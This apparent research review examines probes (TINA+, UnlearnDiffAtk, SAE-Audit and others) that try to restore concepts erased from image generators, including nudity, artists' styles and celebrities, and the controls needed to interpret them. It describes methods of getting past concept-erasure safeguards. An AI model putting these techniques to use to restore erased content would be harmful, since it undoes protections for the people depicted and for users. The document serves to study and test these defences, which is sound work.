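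Much of the variation between objects may come from the detector. TINA+'s averages are only three to eight points below the rates at which Rusanovsky and colleagues' detector recognised the original model's reconstructions, and the objects rank in nearly the same order. TINA+ seems to bring back almost every object that a detector can recognise, with nearly every erasure method. That could mean none of the methods removes much, or that TINA+'s results still depend mainly on a model's general ability to reproduce pictures.

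TINA's result on STEREO is evidence that the probe does respond to something in the edit. In the failed Van Gogh reconstructions that Xiang and colleagues show, the STEREO model kept the composition but lost the brushwork and strong colours, which a probe that simply copied the picture would have kept. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's training disturbs the internal representation of the style. But STEREO also damages unrelated concepts, so it may have made the model worse at painterly texture of any kind. Inverting Monet-style pictures with the same model would help to distinguish between these explanations.

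UnlearnDiffAtk uses a picture to guide its search, but it gives the erased model only three tokens for an object or a style. TINA+ gives the model a seed of 16,384 numbers computed from the picture. Some of the 40-point gap between the two probes for churches must reflect knowledge that words can no longer bring out, but some may reflect detail that the seed supplied, so the gap does not measure how much knowledge the text search missed.

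Fitted word vectors did badly on Van Gogh's style in the same experiments, with rates of 8 per cent for ESD and 4 per cent for STEREO. This was partly because they often produced portraits of Van Gogh instead of paintings in his style. A low rate can therefore mean that the probe recovered something other than the target style.

Xiang and colleagues also erased three celebrities. When they used STEREO, all the text-based searches scored zero, but TINA+ brought back Taylor Swift in 94 per cent of cases, the singer Adam Lambert in 64 per cent and Elon Musk in 46 per cent. Swift's result is the easiest to interpret because the untrained network had failed on her.

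Finally, they tested PixArt, an image generator that uses a transformer in place of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, a mainly convolutional network. After erasure with ESD, PixArt generated no parachutes when prompted for them. TINA+ brought parachutes back for 42 of 50 pictures. The probe evidently works on this type of network too, but the published control used an untrained U-Net, and an untrained transformer might produce false positives in a different way.

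### How much a pass on the control proves

If an untrained network reproduces a concept, the probe is faulty, because the concept cannot have come from the network's weights. A result of zero is weaker evidence. With no false positives in 50 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Xiang and colleagues report this control for one style and one person, so using it to support the 89.5 per cent figure for churches assumes that buildings behave similarly.

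Passing the energy check is necessary but not sufficient for a sound path. Like Rusanovsky and colleagues' likelihood measure, energy doesn't depend on how the numbers are arranged, so a seed containing the outline of a steeple could pass. The penalty applies only to latents with too little energy, and at the last step seeds can pass with an energy as low as about 14,600. Random seeds average 16,384 with a standard deviation of 181, so an ordinary user would practically never draw one that low. TINA+ can therefore show that a path to the concept exists without showing that the model is at all likely to take it.

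The main limitation is that an untrained network lacks general drawing skills as well as the concept. The zero result rules out copying by such a network, but a network with those skills might still produce a church from a detailed seed without having the concept.

Xiang and colleagues could easily have tested this with PixArt. They had switched from tench to parachutes for that model because it could not generate tench even before editing. Inverting their tench pictures with the unedited PixArt would have shown how TINA+ behaves on a capable model that cannot draw the fish when asked. A low recovery rate would have been good evidence that the probe depends on knowledge of the concept, but a high rate would have been ambiguous, because PixArt may have been trained on many pictures of tench without learning to connect them to the word.

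### The same problem in language models

Researchers who study language models had met this difficulty years earlier. They use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal activations. A probe may succeed because the activations encode the property, or because the probe learned the task itself from its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to estimate how much the probe's own learning contributes to its accuracy.

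They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of classifier to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the classifier can only memorise them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On the language model ELMo, a simple linear classifier identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and reached 71.2 per cent on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A classifier with an extra layer was almost equally accurate on parts of speech, at 97.3 per cent, but reached 92.8 per cent on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

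Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network, which processed ELMo's trained word vectors with random weights. The linear classifier still reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, against 96.6 for ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone could not show that the second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the classifier relied more on recognising individual words in the untrained network. Similarly, the untrained network in the TINA+ experiments sits between trained components, Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. A high score there shows that a probe can succeed without learned knowledge, but not that it did so in the erased model.

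The analogous calculation for images subtracts the recovery rate on a model without the concept from the rate on the erased model. For Van Gogh's style with ESD, TINA scores $70 - 60 = 10$ points and TINA+ scores $60 - 0 = 60$. For STEREO, TINA scores minus 16. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, which changes only the task, this one changes only the model. The nearest equivalents to theirs are Rusanovsky and colleagues' shuffled photograph of a church and the idea of training a latent classifier on shuffled labels.

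*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need baselines but argues that the random labels in control tasks are too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. The same objection applies to images, because a shuffled photograph is unlike anything that an image generator has to draw. A probe that fails on a shuffled photograph might still succeed with a realistic object that the model was never trained on.

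*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task, because the model under study may help too. The paper's own probe scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. In an image generator, general drawing skill would help in the same way, so if a probe recovered churches from a model without them, the probe alone would not be responsible.

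Researchers still use such controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares each probe with one trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position in a text. This controls for one thing the probe could exploit, the position of the activation. All 50 probes at the relevant layers outperformed their controls. A good control for an image probe would likewise keep everything the same except the information being tested for.

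### Ranking the probes by what they supply

Another approach measures how much effort a probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to convey the right labels with the probe's help. A probe that has to learn a lot gets a worse score. For image generators, a tester could measure how many bits of information about a church they have to supply before the erased model draws one, and whether a model that never learned churches needs more.

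Nobody can yet count these bits exactly, but we can roughly order the probes from least information to most, based on how much each can pass on and whether the tester fitted it to pictures of the concept. The last column gives the closest thing to a negative control in the experiments so far.

| Probe | What the tester supplies about the concept | Result where the concept is missing |
|---|---|---|
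| Ordinary random sampling | Its name | None |
| Extra noise | Its name and a choice among 24 pictures | None |
| Retraining on unrelated pictures | Nothing intended, perhaps some shared shapes or settings | Image classifiers barely changed |
| Rewording | A phrase or description in ordinary words | None |
| Vocabulary search | Usually three to five tokens, under 80 bits | None |
| Fitted word vector | 768 numbers fitted to between 1 and 100 pictures | Worse results for unfamiliar film characters, with no rate |
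| Completion | An unfinished picture from the original model | A recognisable flower only after about 55 per cent of the steps |
| Latent classifier | Corrections at every step from 17.3 million weights | None |
| Inpainting | About 81 per cent of a picture | None |
| Inverted seed | A whole picture, encoded in 16,384 numbers | 60 per cent for Van Gogh with TINA, 0 with TINA+ |
| Retraining on the concept | Changes to the network's weights, fitted to pictures of the concept | A model trained on photographs learned painters' styles |

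Some adjacent entries in this ranking could swap places. A long description may supply more information than three tokens, even though nobody has fitted it to the erased model. A classifier that responds only to layout may supply less than an unfinished picture after ten steps. Picking the best of 24 pictures adds at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6, bits.

The order matters because a test's place in it determines whether a positive or a negative result is stronger evidence. If ordinary random sampling produces a church, the model almost certainly still represents churches, but if it doesn't, we learn little. If retraining on photographs of churches brings them back, as in *Erased or Dormant?*, the model may have learned them from those photographs alone. If retraining failed to bring them back, that would be much better evidence of removal than a failure of random sampling, provided the training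 method suits the edit.

Success rates are easy to misread without this context. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests a newer probe, IVO, which leaves the prompt unchanged and optimises the starting latent. Across nine erased models, IVO succeeded 70.42 per cent of the time on average. TINA had about the same success rate, and both probes optimise the same 16,384 numbers. In several examples, IVO's pictures also keep scene details from the original model's pictures, so the optimised latent may carry part of a particular picture as well as a cue for the concept. The average alone is therefore weaker evidence that the concept remains than a lower success rate from a few ordinary words would be.

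### Controls for the next round of tests

An untrained network is the easiest control to run, because it needs no training and works with almost any probe. It should come first, to catch probes that can copy a picture through any network. It is nearly useless for probes that rely on the model to do most of the drawing, such as a vocabulary search, because they will always fail on an untrained network.

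A capable model trained without the concept is a much better comparison, and one already exists for art styles. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model on about 9 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. They also trained its image encoder and decoder from scratch, and replaced CLIP's text encoder with one that had learned only from text. Training took 11,432 hours on graphics processors, less than a tenth of what Stable Diffusion 1.4 took. In a sample of 10,000 pictures that passed the filter, 71 still contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but none was a painting.

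Ren and colleagues then trained a small add-on to this model with 9 to 50 paintings by one artist. People preferred the add-on's pictures for style 76.2 per cent of the time over those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. A model can therefore learn a new style from a few paintings, so the return of Van Gogh's style after retraining on his pictures does not show that an erased model had kept it. The speed of relearning might show this, if the erased model needed fewer steps than the photograph-only model to reach the same result.

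The photograph-only model can also be used to compare probes. StyleAligned, which copies a style from a reference picture without further training, scored 0.47 for style similarity on Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 on the photograph-only model. Its success depended heavily on what the model had already learned, while the add-on could teach the style with almost no prior knowledge to build on. Running TINA+ and fitted word vectors on the photograph-only model would show whether they behave more like StyleAligned or the add-on.

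For objects, a tester can use something newer than the original model's training data, like the new character proposed for the latent classifier. A recently launched car would be too easy, because the model was trained on hundreds of similar cars, while an elaborate film costume may be too hard. Using several new objects of different kinds would make the comparison depend less on one choice. The tester also has to check that nothing similar appeared earlier, for instance in concept drawings or under another name.

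Whatever the control, it needs the same search budget as the erased model. In the noise probe of Lu and colleagues, CLIP picks the best of 24 pictures for each prompt. Suppose a model cannot draw churches, but the detector wrongly finds one in 1 per cent of its pictures. The chance that at least one of 24 independent pictures triggers the detector is

$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 0.21$$

If CLIP then picks that picture, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent becomes a recovery rate of about 21 per cent over 24 tries. With 40 tries, the number of samples Lu and colleagues allowed for each UnlearnDiffAtk experiment, the recovery rate would be 33 per cent. Comparing a best-of-24 result with a control that had one try would make a probe look informative even if it detected nothing.

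The 21 per cent is close to the 21.9 per cent that the noise probe scored with UCE, but false positives probably do not fully explain that score. With the same 24 tries, gradient ascent scored 2.7 per cent and STEREO 1.1 per cent, so for those models the detector can hardly have been wrong as often as once in 100 independent pictures. UCE had also scored 16.9 per cent with ordinary random sampling. If that was the rate for a single picture, 24 independent tries with a perfect choice among them should have succeeded almost 99 per cent of the time.

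The actual rate was far lower, so unless CLIP often picked the wrong picture, the tries cannot have been independent, with equal chances of success. Some objects may come back in nearly every try and others in none, and then extra tries add little. The formula therefore gives only how large the effect can be. To measure the effect in a given experiment, a tester has to run all 24 tries on the control model, use CLIP to choose in the same way, and also report the rate for single pictures.

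## November 2026: restoring the concept through internal activations

TINA+ and most of the earlier probes change the network's input. SAE-Audit, built by Shi and colleagues, changes its activations, the numbers that the network's layers pass to one another while it generates a picture. The tester measures how the original model's activations differ between prompts for a cat and prompts for a dog, then adds part of that difference to the activations of a model that no longer draws cats. If cats return, the erased model can still turn this internal signal into a cat, although the signal comes from the original model, which can draw cats.

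### Sparse autoencoders

Stable Diffusion's denoising network computes a vector of several hundred numbers or more at each layer and each position in the half-finished picture. These numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a learned direction that ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as fur or brickwork.

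For an activation vector $h$, an encoder works out how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$u = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d\,u + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest values. The columns of $W_d$ are the features, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ and needs no labels. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recommends TopK over the older penalty on activity because TopK sets the number of active features directly and does not shrink the remaining values.

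Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, the dictionary contains the features $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $K$ is 1. If the encoder measures how far $h$ extends along each feature, the three values are 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder reconstructs $h$ exactly from that one feature, since $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) extended the technique from language models to text-to-image models. They trained autoencoders for each of four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, using 384 million activation vectors from 1.5 million prompts. Adding a feature's direction to part of a picture during generation changed that part in an interpretable way.

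*SAeUron* (2025) used such features for erasure, multiplying the concept's features by a negative number during generation. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), an image-and-language model found visible artifacts in 57 per cent of SAeUron's pictures, compared with 2 per cent of pictures made without erasure. The features located objects well, but steering with them pushed many activations outside their normal range.

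A feature that responds to cats may also not be a unit that the network uses. In tests on language models, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which part of the dictionary stayed random. The partly random versions were only 3 to 8 per cent worse at identifying a property from five features.

### How SAE-Audit builds its direction

Shi and colleagues start with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same busy pavement. Each concept has five kinds of scene, four pairs per kind and ten random seeds per pair, which gives 200 candidates. They use three kinds of scene to find the direction, one to choose its strength and one for the final test.

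A candidate counts only if the original model draws the cat, the dog prompt does not produce one, and the erased model fails to draw it. The last condition excluded 21 per cent of all candidates, in which the erased model still drew the concept when prompted by name. Of the 78 combinations of six erasure methods and thirteen concepts, 67 had enough candidates to test. All use Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two methods are new here: SPEED, which rewrites only the value matrices of cross-attention, and SDErasure, which trains the cross-attention layers.

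The tester then picks the three of the network's 38 blocks where the original model responds most clearly to the concept. For each block, Shi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder with 32 active features on the original model's activations alone, so the erasure doesn't influence it. They then use the same autoencoder to describe both models.

The next step looks for features that respond to cats in the original model but no longer do so after erasure. For feature $i$, let $d_i^N$ be the difference in its activity between a cat prompt and the matching dog prompt in the original model. Its average over many pairs is $\mu_i^N$, and $\mu_i^E$ is the same average in the erased model. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the selection uses

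$$A_i = \frac{|\mu_i^N|}{\text{Std}(d_i^N)}, \qquad R_i = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\mu_i^E}{\mu_i^N},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad V_i = A_i\,(1-R_i)$$

$A_i$ is high when the feature consistently distinguishes cats from dogs. $R_i$ is the share of the difference that remains after erasure, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature's average difference is 2 in the original model, with a standard deviation of 1, and falls to 0.3 in the erased model. Then $A = 2$, $R = 0.15$ and $V = 1.7$. Another feature with an average difference of 3 and the same standard deviation, which keeps 2.7 after erasure, has a $V$ of only $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$.

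The ten features with the highest $V$ in each block form the probe. Their original differences $\mu_i^N$ go into a vector $\pi$, which is zero for all other features. During generation, the tester encodes the erased model's activation, adds $\alpha\pi$, decodes the result and adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Nearly everything in this procedure cancels, and what remains is

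$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_d\,\pi)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength and $\sigma$ undoes the scaling of the activations before encoding. The autoencoder therefore contributes only a direction. When Shi and colleagues deliberately made one dictionary worse in an earlier version of the probe, so that it explained 47 per cent of the variance instead of 78, recovery did not measurably change.

The direction stays the same for every test prompt, seed, step and position in the picture. It consists of at most 3,840 numbers across the three blocks, so in the ranking by information supplied it is closer to a fitted word vector than to an inverted seed. Unlike a seed, it can't specify where the ears appear in the picture.

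The tester adds the concept's activation only to the conditional prediction, so at a guidance scale of 7.5, classifier-free guidance multiplies its effect on the predicted noise by 7.5. An equal change to both predictions would cancel in the difference that guidance scales, so its effect would not be multiplied. This fits Surkov and colleagues' observation that features added to both predictions inhibit each other.

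### Recovery with selected and random features

As a control, Shi and colleagues assigned the same values, in shuffled order, to thirty other features and added the result at the same strength. The table gives the percentage of test pictures in which a detector found the concept, first with the selected features and then with the random ones. A dash marks combinations with too few valid candidates.

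| Concept | Original | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 74 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 72 / 3 | 62 / 0 | 81 / 6 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | – | 100 / 0 | 81 / 44 |
| Truck | 100 | 96 / 4 | 79 / 8 | 62 / 0 | 71 / 0 | 34 / 0 | 80 / 5 |
| Fire hydrant | 100 | 69 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 92 / 4 | 100 / 9 | 56 / 0 | 69 / 3 |
| Van Gogh | 68 | 12 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 | – | – | – |
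| Monet | 47 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Seurat | 84 | 94 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 78 / 0 | – | 91 / 0 | 81 / 14 |
| Kirchner | 89 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 | – | 6 / 0 | 15 / 0 |

The other five concepts are two film characters, Pikachu, a sports brand's logo and nudity. Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered when the selected features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is significant in a paired statistical test. By this rule, they recovered the concept in 26 of the 28 combinations with objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 with styles, characters or the logo.

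The cat results fit the differences in which parts of the network each method changes. UCE changes only cross-attention, so the network can be expected to draw a cat if it receives the missing cat signal by another route. ESD-u trains the rest of the network, and the signal rarely brings cats back after that training. But bicycles and trucks returned with ESD-u too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

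The results for bicycles under SDErasure show why the control is needed. The erasure was weak in these pictures, which averaged 0.40 on the detector's scale even without intervention, against a cut-off of 0.6. Random features pushed 7 of the 16 test pictures over the cut-off, and the selected features pushed 13 (81 per cent) over it. Without the control, this would look like the same kind of result as the 76 per cent for cats under UCE, where random features recovered nothing.

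The main table also makes the probe look more effective than it is with either rule alone for choosing the three blocks. Shi and colleagues ran every test once with each of two rules. One compares the average response to the concept with its variation between prompts, and the other compares it with the size of the background activations. The table reports the better result for each combination, giving priority to recoveries that preserved the rest of the scene. Taken separately, the rules recovered 22 and 37 of the 67 combinations, compared with 40 together. For cats under SDErasure, the first rule gives 81 per cent and the second 6 per cent. For bicycles under ESD-u, the figures are 3 and 100 per cent.

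The group applied both rules to the same test scenes, and an early test result had already influenced how they computed the direction. They therefore describe all the results as exploratory.

### Two fresh tests

To get a cleaner result, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the cat and UCE experiment from public weights and fixed every setting before generating pictures of six new kinds of scene. They kept all 48 pictures, including those the earlier check might have excluded. The detector found a cat in 7 of them with the selected features, and in none with random features or without intervention.

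This is a real effect, but much smaller than 76 per cent. Part of the drop comes from keeping every picture, since the detector found a cat in only 21 of the original model's 48. But the probe still recovers only a third as many cats as the original model draws. The 14.6-point difference from random features would not have counted as a recovery under the earlier rule.

The detector may be too strict. Three people looked at 20 pictures from each condition, and a majority recognised a cat in 12 of the pictures made with the selected features, 2 of those made with random features and 18 of those from the original model. At least two people also agreed that the rest of the scene matched the prompt in 10 of the 20 pictures made with the selected features and 1 of the 20 made with random features.

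The second fresh test used FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator, after a method called Double Projections had erased English springer spaniels from it. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 pictures with the selected features, 8 with random features, 6 without intervention and 26 from the original model. The three-picture difference between selected and random features could easily be chance. The detector's average score rose slightly more with the selected features than with random ones, but random features also produced most of the increase over the erased model without intervention.

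### Fur without a cat

Many pictures that scored below the detector's cut-off still contained parts of the concept. Some were filled with cat fur but showed no cat, and others had an eye and a nose at the edge of the frame. Attempts to restore trucks produced box-shaped buildings and piles of wheels. Where the erased model drew a white animal instead of Pikachu, the probe added Pikachu's ears and cheek marks to the animal.

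Some pictures above the cut-off have the same problem. With the second rule for choosing blocks, bicycles returned in every test picture, but mostly as repeated frames that covered the scene. The prompts also called for a person, but a detector found one in only 1 per cent of these pictures, compared with at least 99 per cent before the intervention.

A detector that had to choose among 40 artists and five generic labels classified up to 94 per cent of the pictures produced with the probe as Seurat's style. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting", the rate for ESD-x fell from 94 to 19 per cent, while the rate for the original model's pictures fell only from 88 to 75. The probe had mostly brought back dots of colour, which the detector labelled as Seurat because it had no better option.

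The intervention uses the same direction at every position. That direction can supply a texture by itself, because a texture looks much the same everywhere. A whole cat on a pavement is stronger evidence that the concept is still present, since the erased model has to place the body and fit its parts together.

The timing of the intervention partly supports this distinction. Across 72 tests, adding the direction only during the first half of generation, when the layout forms, recovered the concept in 19 per cent of pictures, compared with 24 per cent for the full run and 9 per cent for the second half alone. For Seurat under ESD-x, with the second rule, the second half alone recovered the style in 88 per cent of pictures and the first half in 6 per cent, as one would expect of a texture added to a finished layout. There are exceptions, such as cats under SPEED, which also returned more often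 with the second half alone.

### What the random features rule out

The random features show that an equally strong push in an arbitrary direction rarely brings the concept back. Shuffling the values can change the length of the combined vector, because features that point in similar directions add up to a longer one. Shi and colleagues therefore also ran 16 random draws for each combination and scaled each draw to the length of the real direction. The table gives average rates for these and other directions, all with the second rule.

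| What the tester adds | All concepts (%) | Objects (%) | Art styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features whose response weakened | 40 | 68 | 24 |
| Features chosen by SAeUron's score | 35 | 62 | 22 |
| Features with the largest original difference | 22 | 57 | 8 |
| Average difference, without a dictionary | 20 | 20 | 37 |
| Weakened features of another concept | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Random features, 16 draws | 2 | 4 | 1 |

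The fifth row rules out somewhat more than the last, because a direction for trucks carries real visual information and still does not bring back cats. The content of the direction therefore matters. Features that kept their response after erasure also did little. With the first rule, they recovered the concept in 4 per cent of pictures on average, compared with 22 per cent for features whose response had weakened.

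None of these controls shows where the cat comes from. Like a fitted word vector, the direction might make a model that had lost the concept of a cat combine fur, whiskers and other parts it can still draw. The selected features would then outperform the random ones by a wide margin, just as they would if the model had kept the concept and lacked only the cue. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be synthesizing the concept from the supplied information, and they leave open how much the erased model has retained.

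They also added an early version of the cat direction to an ESD-x model while prompting for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 without intervention and 3 with random features. With truck prompts, it found cats in 5 of 40. The direction therefore acts as a replacement for the word "cat", rather than only making the model respond to the word again. It works best when the model is already generating something similar.

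The dictionary can also carry information about the erased concept. In an earlier version of the probe, Shi and colleagues passed a UCE model's activations through the autoencoder and back without adding any direction. This alone restored cats in 16 to 34 per cent of pictures. The autoencoder was trained on the original model's activations for cat and dog prompts, so it may turn an unclear activation into one the original model would have produced. The main probe avoids this by adding back the reconstruction error.

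### Whether the push is stronger than the original signal

At $\alpha = 1$, the tester adds the average difference that the original model shows in the selected features. The strengths used were far higher. Among the 72 tests, every recovered case used a strength of at least 8, and 31 of the tests used 32, the maximum allowed. A strength above 1 is not unreasonable, because the average includes background positions where a cat feature is inactive. But a high enough strength could have effects that the signal never has in the original model.

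In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied this problem in language models. Researchers often copy part of a model's activation from one input into another and treat a larger change in the output as better evidence that this part carries the concept. In one example, a single learned direction changed a model's verdict on a film review three times as much as replacing the whole input did. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to training that rewards a larger effect, and proposed using the effect of copying the whole activation as a reference.

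SAE-Audit does not train its direction this way, but it chooses the strength that gives the highest detector score on the validation scenes. Shi and colleagues also ran something close to the proposed reference on five combinations. At every step, they replaced the erased model's activations in the three blocks with those the original model computed from the same latent. This brought cats back in 89 per cent of pictures for ESD-x and 92 per cent for UCE. The sparse direction at the same blocks brought them back less often, in 53 and 76 per cent of pictures respectively.

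The average difference without a dictionary looks more suspicious. It produced Monet's style in 88 per cent of pictures from an ESD-u model, although the detector finds that style in only 47 per cent of the original model's pictures. Its pictures for such styles have the brushwork but not the composition, so the direction itself is probably adding the texture.

Copying the activation along a direction can also change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions with two components. One varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. Copying the activation along such a direction changes the output as if the direction represented the concept. In an erased model, a similar effect might produce a cat without showing that the usual pathway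 still works.

### What a failed attempt means

The Monet result also shows that failing to restore a concept is weak evidence that it was erased. The thirty selected features never restored Monet under either rule for any of the six methods, but the denser direction did at the same blocks. For Van Gogh's style under ESD-x, SAE-Audit reached at most 12 per cent, while a fitted word vector recovered the style in every test picture.

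Restoration sometimes fails because of the choice of blocks. For Van Gogh under ESD-x, even copying the original model's complete activations into the three blocks chosen by the first rule recovered nothing, so selecting different features within those blocks was unlikely to help.

In other cases the result depends on which features are chosen. On the 48 fresh cat pictures, Shi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing thirty features, keeping the blocks, dictionaries, strength and length of push the same. The features chosen by their own score $V$ brought back 8 cats. Those chosen by SAeUron's score, which compares a feature's share of total activity with and without the concept, brought back 21, as many as the detector found in the original model's pictures. A zero from SAE-Audit therefore applies only to the direction, blocks and strengths that the tester tried.

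### Testing the direction on a model without the concept

An earlier experiment on image classifiers came closer to a negative control. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, encoded each picture with the original and the unlearned classifier, then moved the class's features in the unlearned classifier towards their original values and well past them. They did the same with a classifier retrained without the class. This retrained classifier labelled none of the bird pictures correctly before the intervention and 96 to nearly 100 per cent correctly afterwards, depending on the layer.

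Jang and colleagues conclude that the classifier had kept bird features from its pre-training on a large general collection of pictures, which may explain why it could represent birds. But the retraining presumably included no examples linking those features to the answer "bird", so the injected values may have supplied the answer as well. A similar result in an image generator would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

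A failure would mean little in the obvious test for SAE-Audit, which is to add the original model's cat direction to a generator that never learned cats. Two networks trained separately can represent the same thing along different directions, so the cat direction might be meaningless in the second network. The same problem affects Jang and colleagues' result for EU-K, a method that reinitialises some of the layers. EU-K scored zero after every intervention, which they interpreted as deletion, but there is no reason to expect the new layers to respond to the old directions.

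Using a new character, like the one suggested for the latent classifier, would avoid the mismatch. The tester would briefly train a copy of Stable Diffusion on the character, measure the character's direction in that copy, and add the direction to the original model. The two models would share nearly all their weights, so the direction should represent nearly the same thing in both. How often the character then appeared could serve as the baseline for the 76 per cent that SAE-Audit recorded for cats under UCE.
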